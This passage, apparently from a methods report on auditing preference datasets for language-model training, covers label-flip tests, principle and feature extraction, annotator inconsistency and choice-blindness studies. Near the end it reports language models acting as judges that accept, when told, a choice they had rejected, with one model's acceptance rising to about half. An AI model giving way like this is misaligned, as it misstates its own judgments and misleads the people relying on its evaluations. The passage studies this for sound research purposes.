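2. Find the prompts that raise the subject, and draw a random sample of their pairs from each batch or source.
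3. Hide the labels and have two people mark which answer is closer to the traditional end, whether both are equally close, or whether the dimension is irrelevant to the prompt.
4. For each pair that differs, also record differences in length, formatting and refusal.
5. Estimate how many useful pairs the whole dataset contains, and compare this with the number the claim needs.

Annotators may reject an answer because it is off topic. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, although 75 per cent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability had little to do with what the user had asked, so those labels are poor evidence that the annotators didn't care about the environment.

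Data from PRISM show why other differences between the answers are worth recording. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 answers. The ratings were related at least as strongly to length, formatting and the language of refusal, which participants had not been asked about, as to textual signs of the qualities they had been asked about. If the traditional answer is usually longer, a label favouring it may reflect only a preference for long answers.

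Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pairs about family life, and the auditor samples 400.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One answer is more traditional, and the two are otherwise similar | 9 |
| One answer is more traditional, but they also differ in length, formatting or refusal | 15 |
| Both are equally secular | 310 |
| Both are equally traditional | 12 |
| The dimension is irrelevant to the prompt | 54 |

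Only 24 of the 400 pairs, or 6 per cent, differ on the dimension, which suggests about 300 in the full 5,000. Counting only the 9 cleaner pairs gives an estimate of about 110, but with so few in the sample, the true number could be from about 60 to 210. With 110 independent labels, the margin of error on the share favouring traditional answers would be about 9 percentage points, just small enough to test a claim to within 10 points. It would be wider if a few annotators had supplied most of the labels. If the sample had contained no differing pairs, the full dataset could still have had up to about 40.

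An AI judge can check many more pairs, but when real differences are rare, a larger share of those it reports will be false. Suppose 6 per cent of pairs differ, and the judge detects 85 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the pairs that don't differ. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged pairs will be false alarms, so a person should check them. Meta's researchers reduced this risk in their training experiment by letting GPT-4o answer that a dimension was irrelevant or that the answers were tied. They also showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdicts conflicted.

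Counting the pairs whose answers differ doesn't require labels, so a developer can do it before paying annotators and replace answers that are too similar. An auditor who finds too few differing pairs in a finished dataset should report that the dataset cannot measure the preference, rather than that the annotators had none.

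## Inferring which qualities the labels favour

Once an auditor knows that paired answers differ in some quality, they can use the labels to see which way the annotators chose. Movva and colleagues call a quality an "expressed preference" if it predicts the choice. For example, if neutral answers about abortion beat ones that take a side more often than chance would explain, neutrality is an expressed preference in that dataset.

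Researchers have developed several methods for finding such preferences in datasets too large to read. A label-flip test can check whether a method's results reflect preferences. The auditor swaps the labels in every pair, so the rejected answer becomes the preferred one, and runs the method again. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one neutral and one committed answer, and annotators preferred the neutral answer in 700. After the swap, the neutral answer is labelled as preferred in only 300, so a finding that annotators favour neutrality reverses. A finding that half the answers are neutral stays the same because it doesn't depend on the labels.

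This test isn't an established standard, and a method can pass it and still be wrong. But it needs no new data, and its outcome is sometimes clear from a method's published figures.

### Sorting texts by the values they contain

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, started with a list of human values and looked for them in preference datasets. To build the list, they searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for "human value" and narrowed 2,361 articles to 120 that seemed relevant to AI. They assigned each article one main value and grouped the values into seven categories.

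Five researchers then labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, giving each the category that fitted best. On the 200 texts that all five labelled, their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). They used these labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, and applied it to three full datasets. The classifier was about 80 per cent accurate on labelled texts it hadn't trained on, and 84 per cent accurate on 500 later classifications that people checked.

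The table shows the two most common categories in HH-RLHF and the rarest. "Information seeking" means wanting information for immediate use, such as where to get a flu vaccination, while "wisdom and knowledge" means wanting to understand something.

| Texts | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, labelled by hand | 30.75% | 36.96% | 3.12% |
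| HH-RLHF, preferred | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets are oriented towards information and much less towards values such as justice and well-being. However, their percentages describe what the texts are about and are not evidence of what annotators favoured. The researchers didn't run a label-flip test, but its result can be worked out from their figures. Flipping every label in HH-RLHF would swap the rows for preferred and rejected texts, and no figure would change by more than 0.13 percentage points. The WebGPT and Alpaca figures wouldn't change at all, because they classified the first answer in each WebGPT record whether or not it had won, and a single answer to each Alpaca instruction.

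The two HH-RLHF rows are similar partly because the two transcripts in a record are usually identical until the last reply. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. If it kept the beginning of each text, as such classifiers usually do, then in longer conversations it never processed the replies that differed.

The categories also do not record which side an answer takes. In one preferred text that the researchers placed under civility and tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women. The reply goes along with this and suggests changing the definition of a woman. The text is about tolerance, but a label favouring that reply is hardly evidence of a preference for tolerance.

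An auditor could still use the classifier to study preferences by comparing the two answers within each pair, but the published totals suggest this would reveal little. Across 169,352 pairs, the classifier placed only about 220 more preferred texts than rejected ones under wisdom and knowledge. The totals are more useful for checking coverage, since only about 3,000 of the preferred texts concern justice or rights.

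### Compressing the labels into written principles

In Constitutional AI, a judge turns written principles into labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this by starting with the labels and looking for principles that would reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

1. Show a language model a pair of answers and the label, and ask for short rules that might explain the choice. A second version of the request asks specifically for bad qualities that might explain it.
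2. Group the rules that have similar meanings.
3. Pick one rule at random from each group.
4. Ask the model which answer each rule favours in each pair, or whether the rule is irrelevant, and compare its replies with the labels.
5. Discard rules that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. Rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keep the top few, usually five.

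To check the resulting list of principles, the researchers asked a language model to use it to choose between answers. The reconstruction accuracy is the share of the model's choices that match the labels. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

Findeis and colleagues ran the label-flip test to see whether a model could follow principles it would normally reject. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with four human judgements each. In each of six runs, they derived principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65.

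| Labels | Accuracy of GPT-4o without principles | Accuracy with principles | Qualities favoured in the most accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 68.5% | Detailed context, practical examples, redundant information |
| Flipped | 26.9% | 66.4% | Less engaging language, nonsensical logic, lack of detail about achievements |

The principles change with the labels, so the method passes. The flipped labels also give better evidence that the principles contain real information about the dataset. With the original labels, GPT-4o did slightly better without any principles because its own preferences resembled the annotators', so the list may have contributed little to its 68.5 per cent accuracy. With flipped labels, which went against the model's own preferences, the list raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy with flipped labels ranged from 54 to 72 per cent across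 runs, and averaged 61 per cent when the researchers repeated the experiment with 324 pairs for each stage.

An auditor should be wary of any single list, though, because several may fit the same labels equally well, as Findeis and colleagues point out. One run on the original AlpacaEval labels produced a principle favouring verbose and repetitive answers, while another produced one favouring correct spelling and grammar. A harmful principle that predicts the labels deserves investigation, but a list without harmful principles doesn't show that the dataset is free of them.

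Testing one rule on several datasets is more informative. Findeis and colleagues did this with rules that might reveal a bias, using about 13,000 labels. One rule favoured answers that put neutrality above providing information. Where it applied, it matched 58 per cent of the labels in PRISM but only 41 per cent in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. A rule favouring numbered lists did well in both, matching 72 per cent in PRISM and 62 per cent in the Chatbot Arena data.

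#### A list of principles is not a complete rule

Suppose a list of principles favours detail, practical examples and brevity. Answer A is detailed and has examples, and answer B is short. If each principle has one vote, A wins by two to one. A language model given the same list might give brevity more weight for this question and choose B.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting labels from a list of inferred principles, using six sets of models on PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. On pairs that weren't used to infer the principles, a model reading the list reproduced 64.5 per cent of the labels, and a majority vote of the principles reproduced 60.7 per cent. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs.

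Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both classed a principle as relevant to a pair, they chose the same answer about 72 per cent of the time. When one model was asked twice, it chose the same answer 80.5 per cent of the time, so randomness explains only part of the disagreement.

Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and had a model rewrite borderline ones after seeing examples where they failed. This raised agreement between the model and the majority vote to 78 per cent and brought their accuracies within a point of each other. An auditor who uses this method should publish the models and the procedure for combining principles along with the list. A majority vote is better to publish because anyone with the stored votes can recount them.

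### Learning how answers differ, then predicting the choice

Movva and colleagues look for differences between the two answers in each pair before they analyse the labels. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active in any one pair.

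At this stage a feature is only a number, so the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. The model writes a short description, such as "refuses user's request". A second model, given only the description, judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. If its judgments don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature.

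Only then do they use the labels. For each remaining feature, they fit a logistic regression:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z measures how much more strongly the feature is present in A than in B, and is negative if it is stronger in B. The variable ℓ is the difference in word count, and the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The regression estimates α, β and γ from the labels. Including ℓ keeps the effect of length from being mistaken for the effect of a feature that is common in long answers.

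Suppose α is 0, β is 0.4 and the answers are equally long. A then has a 60 per cent chance of winning if z is 1 and a 40 per cent chance if z is −1. Movva and colleagues make the results easier to read by converting β into the average change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

Flipping all the labels in a dataset would change the sign of every coefficient but not its size, because each probability becomes 1 minus itself, and 1 − σ(x) equals σ(−x). The paper didn't test this, but it follows from the formula. A feature that raised an answer's chance of winning by 14 points would lower it by 14. The list of features would stay the same, as it should, because it describes measurable preferences.

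#### How well the features predict the labels

Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the probability that the regression assigns A a higher chance of winning in a randomly drawn pair that A won than in a randomly drawn pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For comparison, they fine-tuned a reward model on each dataset, which shows roughly how predictable the labels are. LMArena is the current name of Chatbot Arena, and the Reddit data comes from Stanford Human Preferences.

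| Dataset | AUC of the features | AUC of the reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The researchers also had a language model compare 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices with the four features active in the corresponding pair of answers. The model found at least one match for 60.4 per cent of the explanations, compared with 33.3 per cent when it was given four inactive features picked at random. This is good evidence that the features are things people notice when they compare answers.

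The match rate of 60.4 per cent is not evidence that the regression has the direction right. The researchers told the language model to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised a list would count as a match for a feature about avoiding lists. Flipping every label would not change the match rate. It would not change the AUCs either, because the flipped labels would be exactly as predictable as the originals. An auditor who wants to check the direction has to read the pairs and the explanations.

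### What the labels favour in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues also analysed PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model. The table lists two of the features they found in each dataset. Each effect is the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect |
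|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 |
| | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
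| | Prose instead of a list | −48 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| | Advises on committing or hiding wrongdoing | −30 |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language | +43 |
| | Short, minimal answer | −34 |

The labels in HH-RLHF favour refusals, while those in LMArena count against them. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the refused requests were often sexual or otherwise unsafe, and visitors almost always chose the answer that complied. A developer who combined the two datasets would train a model on contradictory labels.

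This doesn't necessarily mean the two groups had different values. LMArena's visitors judge answers to requests they made themselves, and presumably want the requests fulfilled. Anthropic's red-teaming workers had to identify the more harmful reply. The same person could have supplied both kinds of label.

The HH-RLHF result also suggests that Anthropic correctly reversed most of its red-teaming labels. If it had left them all as the workers gave them, engaging with violent or illegal requests would probably appear as a favoured quality, but the effect is negative. A minority of errors could still easily go unnoticed in an average.

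To see whether the LMArena labels affect a model, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. It scored 46.2 per cent on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25 per cent, while a model trained on the original labels scored 8.9 per cent. Scores on other subjects hardly changed. The method had therefore located specific labels that made the reward model less safe.

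#### Neutral answers in PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment contain different kinds of answers, so their labels can show different things. PRISM's labels mostly concern how a model should handle a sensitive subject. Substantive information about abortion raised an answer's chance of winning by 11 points, and a neutral tone without partisan language raised it by 9. Asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8, and declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. An auditor making a claim about "neutral" answers should therefore treat balanced discussion and refusal to comment as separate qualities.

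Community Alignment's labels show more about which advice annotators favoured. Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority gained 17 points, while luxury lost 10 and unusual recommendations lost 7. Making the answer depend on the individual's preferences, as the hedging answer about hot dogs does, gained only 1 point. Movva and colleagues kept only English prompts, so these figures leave out annotators' conversations in other languages.

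The descriptions of the features also need checking. In the Reddit data, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote has an effect of +29 points, while one described as detailed responses of several sentences with explanations has an effect of −10. The two features must differ in some way that the descriptions don't capture. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of values for the feature.

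### Whether anyone can now summarise the labels

A list of 22 features summarises the LMArena labels quite well, capturing nearly all of what a reward model can predict. For HH-RLHF, the features account for only 30 per cent of the reward model's gain over guessing, so the summary misses most of what a model could learn from the labels. Bai and colleagues doubted that anyone could summarise the collective effect of tens of thousands of labels, and their doubt holds up better for HH-RLHF, which is the kind of data they had in mind.

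Much of that shortfall arises before the embeddings are reduced to features. A regression on the full embeddings reached an AUC of only about 0.65 on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.789 for the reward model. Better embeddings might therefore improve the summary without making it longer.

A summary of a whole dataset also tends to miss rare subjects. In PRISM, the feature about abortion was present in only 4 per cent of pairs, although PRISM had encouraged people to discuss controversial topics. In an ordinary dataset, abortion might not appear among 32 features or five principles, even if it came up in several hundred pairs.

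An auditor with a specific representation claim can mark the pairs that differ on the relevant quality and run the regression on those pairs alone, without waiting for the quality to surface. Movva and colleagues did something similar when comparing datasets. They used an AI judge to mark 12 general qualities, such as jokes and emotional support, in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Testing the claim directly answers the objection from volume better than any overall summary does.

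### Why a quality that predicts the choice may not be the reason for it

Annotators might compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one list and one prose answer, and always choose the one with more practical advice, regardless of format. If the list happens to be more practical in 80 pairs, a regression would show a strong preference for lists. The other 20 pairs reveal the mistake, because the prose answer is more practical in those and wins every time.

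Movva and colleagues estimate each feature's effect separately and control only for length, so some of these effects may partly reflect other features that occur alongside them. In Community Alignment, for example, part of the apparent dislike of prose could be a liking for practical suggestions. They also put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 remained statistically significant, so most of these features are not just stand-ins for one another. But a regression can't control for a quality that nobody has measured, such as whether an answer was correct.

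The reason for an annotator's choice may also lie outside the answers, for example in guidelines that reward well-commented code. Annotators' written explanations of their choices help, but psychologists have found that people are poor at identifying the causes of their own judgments.

The distinction may matter less to a developer, because a model trained on the 100 pairs could learn to write lists even though no annotator cared about them. An auditor who wants to predict a model's behaviour therefore has good reason to report every strong predictor, but would need more evidence to infer what people valued.

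The best evidence would come from an experiment in which people choose between two versions of an answer that differ only in format, to see whether they still prefer lists. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses interventions to check written explanations of a reward model's preferences, but these tests show what affects the model's scores, not why the annotators chose as they did. With a fixed dataset, the original annotators may be impossible to reach, and new ones may choose for different reasons.

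### Favoured by whom

The HH-RLHF percentages, the AlpacaEval principles and the effects in the seven datasets would stay the same if the annotators' identifiers were shuffled, because none of those analyses uses them. A finding that the labels favour neutral answers in 70 per cent of pairs is therefore equally compatible with a nationwide consensus and with the habits of 20 busy crowdworkers. Attributing the preference to a group requires annotator-level data.

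An average preference can also hide annotators who disagree with it. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. The preference for lists over prose was the strongest in the dataset and varied the most. An estimated 18 per cent of annotators preferred prose.

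## Testing whether the labels record stable preferences

A quality can predict annotators' choices even if many of them would choose differently next week. Suppose again that annotators choose the neutral answer in 70 per cent of 2,000 pairs about abortion. Some annotators may have a settled view about neutrality, some may have formed one when they saw the question, and some may have clicked at random because the task required an answer. Training treats all the resulting labels alike. Before attributing a preference for neutrality to anyone, an auditor should find out how many of these choices the annotators would make again.

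### Four things a label can record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much preference data may not record preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response. The table illustrates these with scores, from 1 to 100, that individual PRISM participants gave to the same answer.

| Type | What happened | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no view but had to respond | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
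| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that just repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
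| Genuine preference | The annotator had a real view, though perhaps not a fully settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion to report. Later survey researchers suggested that such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that results change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know".

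The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options in mind and construct a preference when someone asks for one. The method of asking can then affect the preference they express. For example, people may choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. They also respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent mortality rate.

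A constructed preference can still be informative. Someone who chooses answer A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. They worry more about choices that involve values, where wording or order may decide the outcome.

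### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing the scores that the same person gave to similar items. They converted PRISM's texts into embeddings and treated two items as similar if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings, was at least 0.9. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent.

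Of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind this rate, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the answers differed at least slightly, so the rate doesn't measure how often people contradicted themselves about the same text. The size of the pool is also uncertain, because an appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same threshold, 55 per cent of them inconsistent. That larger pool may include quite different answers to one prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. The paper's claim that a typical participant was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs seems to come from the larger pool, so it needs the same caution.

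The researchers then looked only at inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. There were 44, with an average gap of 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These 44 pairs can't show how common inconsistency is, because the paper doesn't report how many exact repeats people scored consistently. The pairs may also come from fewer than 44 people, since the three scores for the reply to "Hello" make three pairs. Eighteen of the pairs concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. Only four concerned contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes.

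The classification also required considerable judgment. For each pair, the researchers considered whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so all 18 generic pairs were classified as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look the same as a very unstable constructed preference.

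PRISM's design allows for other explanations. Participants scored two answers at a time after the opening turn, so some identical answers may have appeared on screen together. A participant may also have scored an answer relative to the others shown with it, or in light of the conversation so far. Kirk and colleagues warn that the slider adds noise to each person's scores.

### Similar requests in PluriHarms

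The other dataset came from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters didn't compare answers, so this isn't a preference dataset in the usual sense. There were no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. They found that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7 per cent) differed by at least 15 points.

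All 673 came from seven pairs of prompts, and some of those prompts probably deserved different ratings. Li and colleagues had used a language model to write eleven versions of each request, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of the seven pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of these pairs, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked which personal details it records. Going by the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were people who correctly rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

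The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. Across these pairs, 29 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. The share that differed by more than 30 points was 5 per cent for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24 per cent for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

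Laypeople may not see even these prompts as equivalent. One reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximizing power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering. Participants rated the alarm request 15 points higher on average. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were more harmful, and the paper acknowledges that independent checks would help.

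The ratings were far from random overall. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the harm level they requested from the language model and the ratings people gave.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects a group's verdict. For this they used a different measure, based on themes such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random

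A ratio of 1 means someone's ratings within a theme are as scattered as a random selection of their ratings. Most participants averaged below 1. The more consistent half of participants rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. The researchers report that removing the less consistent half reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

The published percentage is probably too high. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 per cent), and drawing from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts together make 18.7 per cent, so the published figure seems to combine them.

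The ratio also doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Someone who rates a question about privacy law 5 and a request to steal medical records 95 has a high variance within the privacy theme, but the two ratings are compatible. Someone who rates everything about privacy 80 has no variance. The stricter half may therefore be people who judge by topic. Using the ratio to clean a dataset would remove many of the more permissive annotators, which would change whose values the dataset represents. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

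### Other explanations for inconsistency

Annotators may give inconsistent labels because they aren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Neither finding rules out inattention, because someone can pass a check and still skim a later answer, and people may well take less care over a greeting than over a question about abortion.

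Mouse tracking can measure attention more directly. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people on Prolific each judge ten pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The software blurred the text except where the mouse pointed, so it could record what people read. Annotators uncovered less than a tenth of the words in only 1.9 per cent of trials, although they often skipped the ends of answers. They agreed less on pairs that took longer to read, which suggests that difficult choices cause more of the disagreement than haste does. However, people may read blurred text more carefully than an ordinary page.

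Averaging over many labels doesn't remove an effect that pushes everyone in the same direction, such as a phrase that makes one answer sound alarming. Random inconsistencies only weaken a result. If 800 of the 2,000 labels about abortion were coin tosses, about 400 of those would favour the neutral answer. The full dataset has 1,400 neutral choices, so the other 1,000 would be among the remaining 1,200 labels. About 83 per cent of the settled choices would then favour neutrality, compared with 70 per cent in the full dataset.

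Statistical models can estimate how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues consider these models useful, but warn that treating all inconsistency as noise would mix answers that contain no information with answers that depend on the wording. Telling the two kinds of answer apart requires repeated and reworded items, whichever model an analyst uses. The researchers concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in preference datasets or how much they affect trained models.

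### Whether annotators notice a changed choice

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one the person rejected and see whether the person objects. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps when they happened. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the method to preference labelling.

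Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. On half the trials, they then saw one answer on a new page, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify the choice. In four of these ten trials, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went unnoticed or at least unreported.

| What the justification showed | Share of swaps |
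|---|---|
| The participant objected to the swap | 9% |
| The reasons fitted the original choice | 34.5% |
| The reasons fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| The reasons were too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

People therefore adopted the other answer less readily than the 91 per cent figure suggests. They defended something specific to it in only about a fifth of cases, and in about a third they were still giving reasons for their original choice. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swapping afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and assumed it was a technical error.

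The experiment tests people's memory and their willingness to complain more than the stability of their preferences. The page didn't display the two answers together, and Wu didn't ask participants to choose again later. Someone could miss every swap and still make the same 20 choices the next day. The sample is also small, language models coded most of the justifications, and ordinary preference tasks often don't ask for a justification. The experiment is more useful for showing that annotators can give a sensible reason for a choice they didn't make, so a plausible explanation in a dataset is weak evidence that the label is right.

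AI judges can also accept a choice they didn't make as their own. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then told them they had preferred the one they rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5 per cent of the time. But some accepted it much more often when their first reply had given a choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

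A developer who tests a reward model may not notice that the labels it was trained on are unstable. When Wu randomly reversed 10 per cent of the training labels in HH-RLHF, a small reward model's accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Whether distress changes what annotators prefer

Annotators' choices might also shift with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people under sustained strain, such as from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose annotators give a fifth of their labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The share of labels favouring comfort would then rise by 3 points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't reduce that increase.

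The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data of its own. Its evidence about strain comes mostly from content moderators, who repeatedly see violent and abusive material, and little direct evidence exists about people who compare chatbot answers. The central prediction is that annotators come to like validating answers more as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require records that only companies and their vendors have.

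An auditor with timestamps and annotator identifiers could look for signs of unstable preferences, such as choices that drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The auditor would have to adjust for changes in the subject of the prompts, the model that wrote the answers and the instructions. If the drift disappeared after these adjustments, that would count against the hypothesis that the preferences are unstable.

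### When annotators agree on the word but not its meaning

All these tests check whether annotators change their answers, so they miss annotators whose standards are consistent but differ from one another's. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each annotator could repeat their own answers every time, so a repeat test would rate all three as reliable. Combining their labels would still average three different qualities.

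If annotators disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, it may make sense to train models that adapt to the user. If they disagree only because they read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it, perhaps by asking about accuracy and emotional support separately.

Psychologists who design tests use differential item functioning analysis to find such problems. They take people from different groups who respond similarly overall and check whether the groups respond differently to a particular item. For example, an auditor could take annotators from two countries who chose the more detailed answer equally often across 30 pairs. If 80 per cent of those in one country but 40 per cent in the other chose the more detailed answer to a question about grief, that pair would need a closer look, because one group might have read "helpful" as "comforting".

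Researchers can't tell from the statistics alone whether the groups understood "helpful" differently or have different values about grief. They can interview annotators about how they understood the question, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 interviews. Researchers could also give new annotators an explicit definition of "helpful" and see whether the gap between the groups closes.

### What a dataset needs for these tests

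The basic tests depend on five features that developers have to plan before collection.

| Feature | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Repeated items | Whether a person makes the same choice again |
| Reworded items | Whether the choice depends on the phrasing |
| Randomised order, with positions recorded | Whether people favour an answer because of where it appears |
| Timestamps | Whether choices drift, and how long people had to forget an item before seeing it again |
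| Annotator identifiers | Whether two labels came from the same person |

The order of options can strongly affect which one people choose. Wu cites an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, though none mentioned position as a reason.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that gives only a rough estimate of each person's consistency. If someone makes the same choice both times on 16 of 20 pairs, their true consistency rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. Pooling all annotators' repeats gives a much better estimate for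 the whole dataset.

Even a precisely measured repeat rate can have more than one explanation. In the example where 40 per cent of the abortion labels are coin tosses, annotators would repeat their choices 80 per cent of the time, because a coin toss matches the previous one half the time. But the rate would also be 80 per cent if nobody tossed a coin and every annotator favoured one answer in each pair, choosing it about 89 per cent of the time. Reworded items and interviews can help an auditor decide which explanation is closer to the truth.

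Most widely used preference datasets lack the repeats, rewordings or timing data for these tests, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to rely on PRISM and PluriHarms. Even if the same person judged a pair in HH-RLHF twice, nobody outside Anthropic could tell, because the public records have no annotator identifiers. A developer that kept private logs could release them, and one that can still contact its annotators could ask them to repeat some choices. After several years, though, a different answer might reflect a real change of mind.

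## Linking the preferences to groups of people

An anonymous label does not show who the annotator is, even if the annotator has a settled preference and expresses it every time. This is a problem for any claim that a dataset represents a particular group of people, because very different groups could have produced the same labels.

### Why anonymous labels can't show who disagrees

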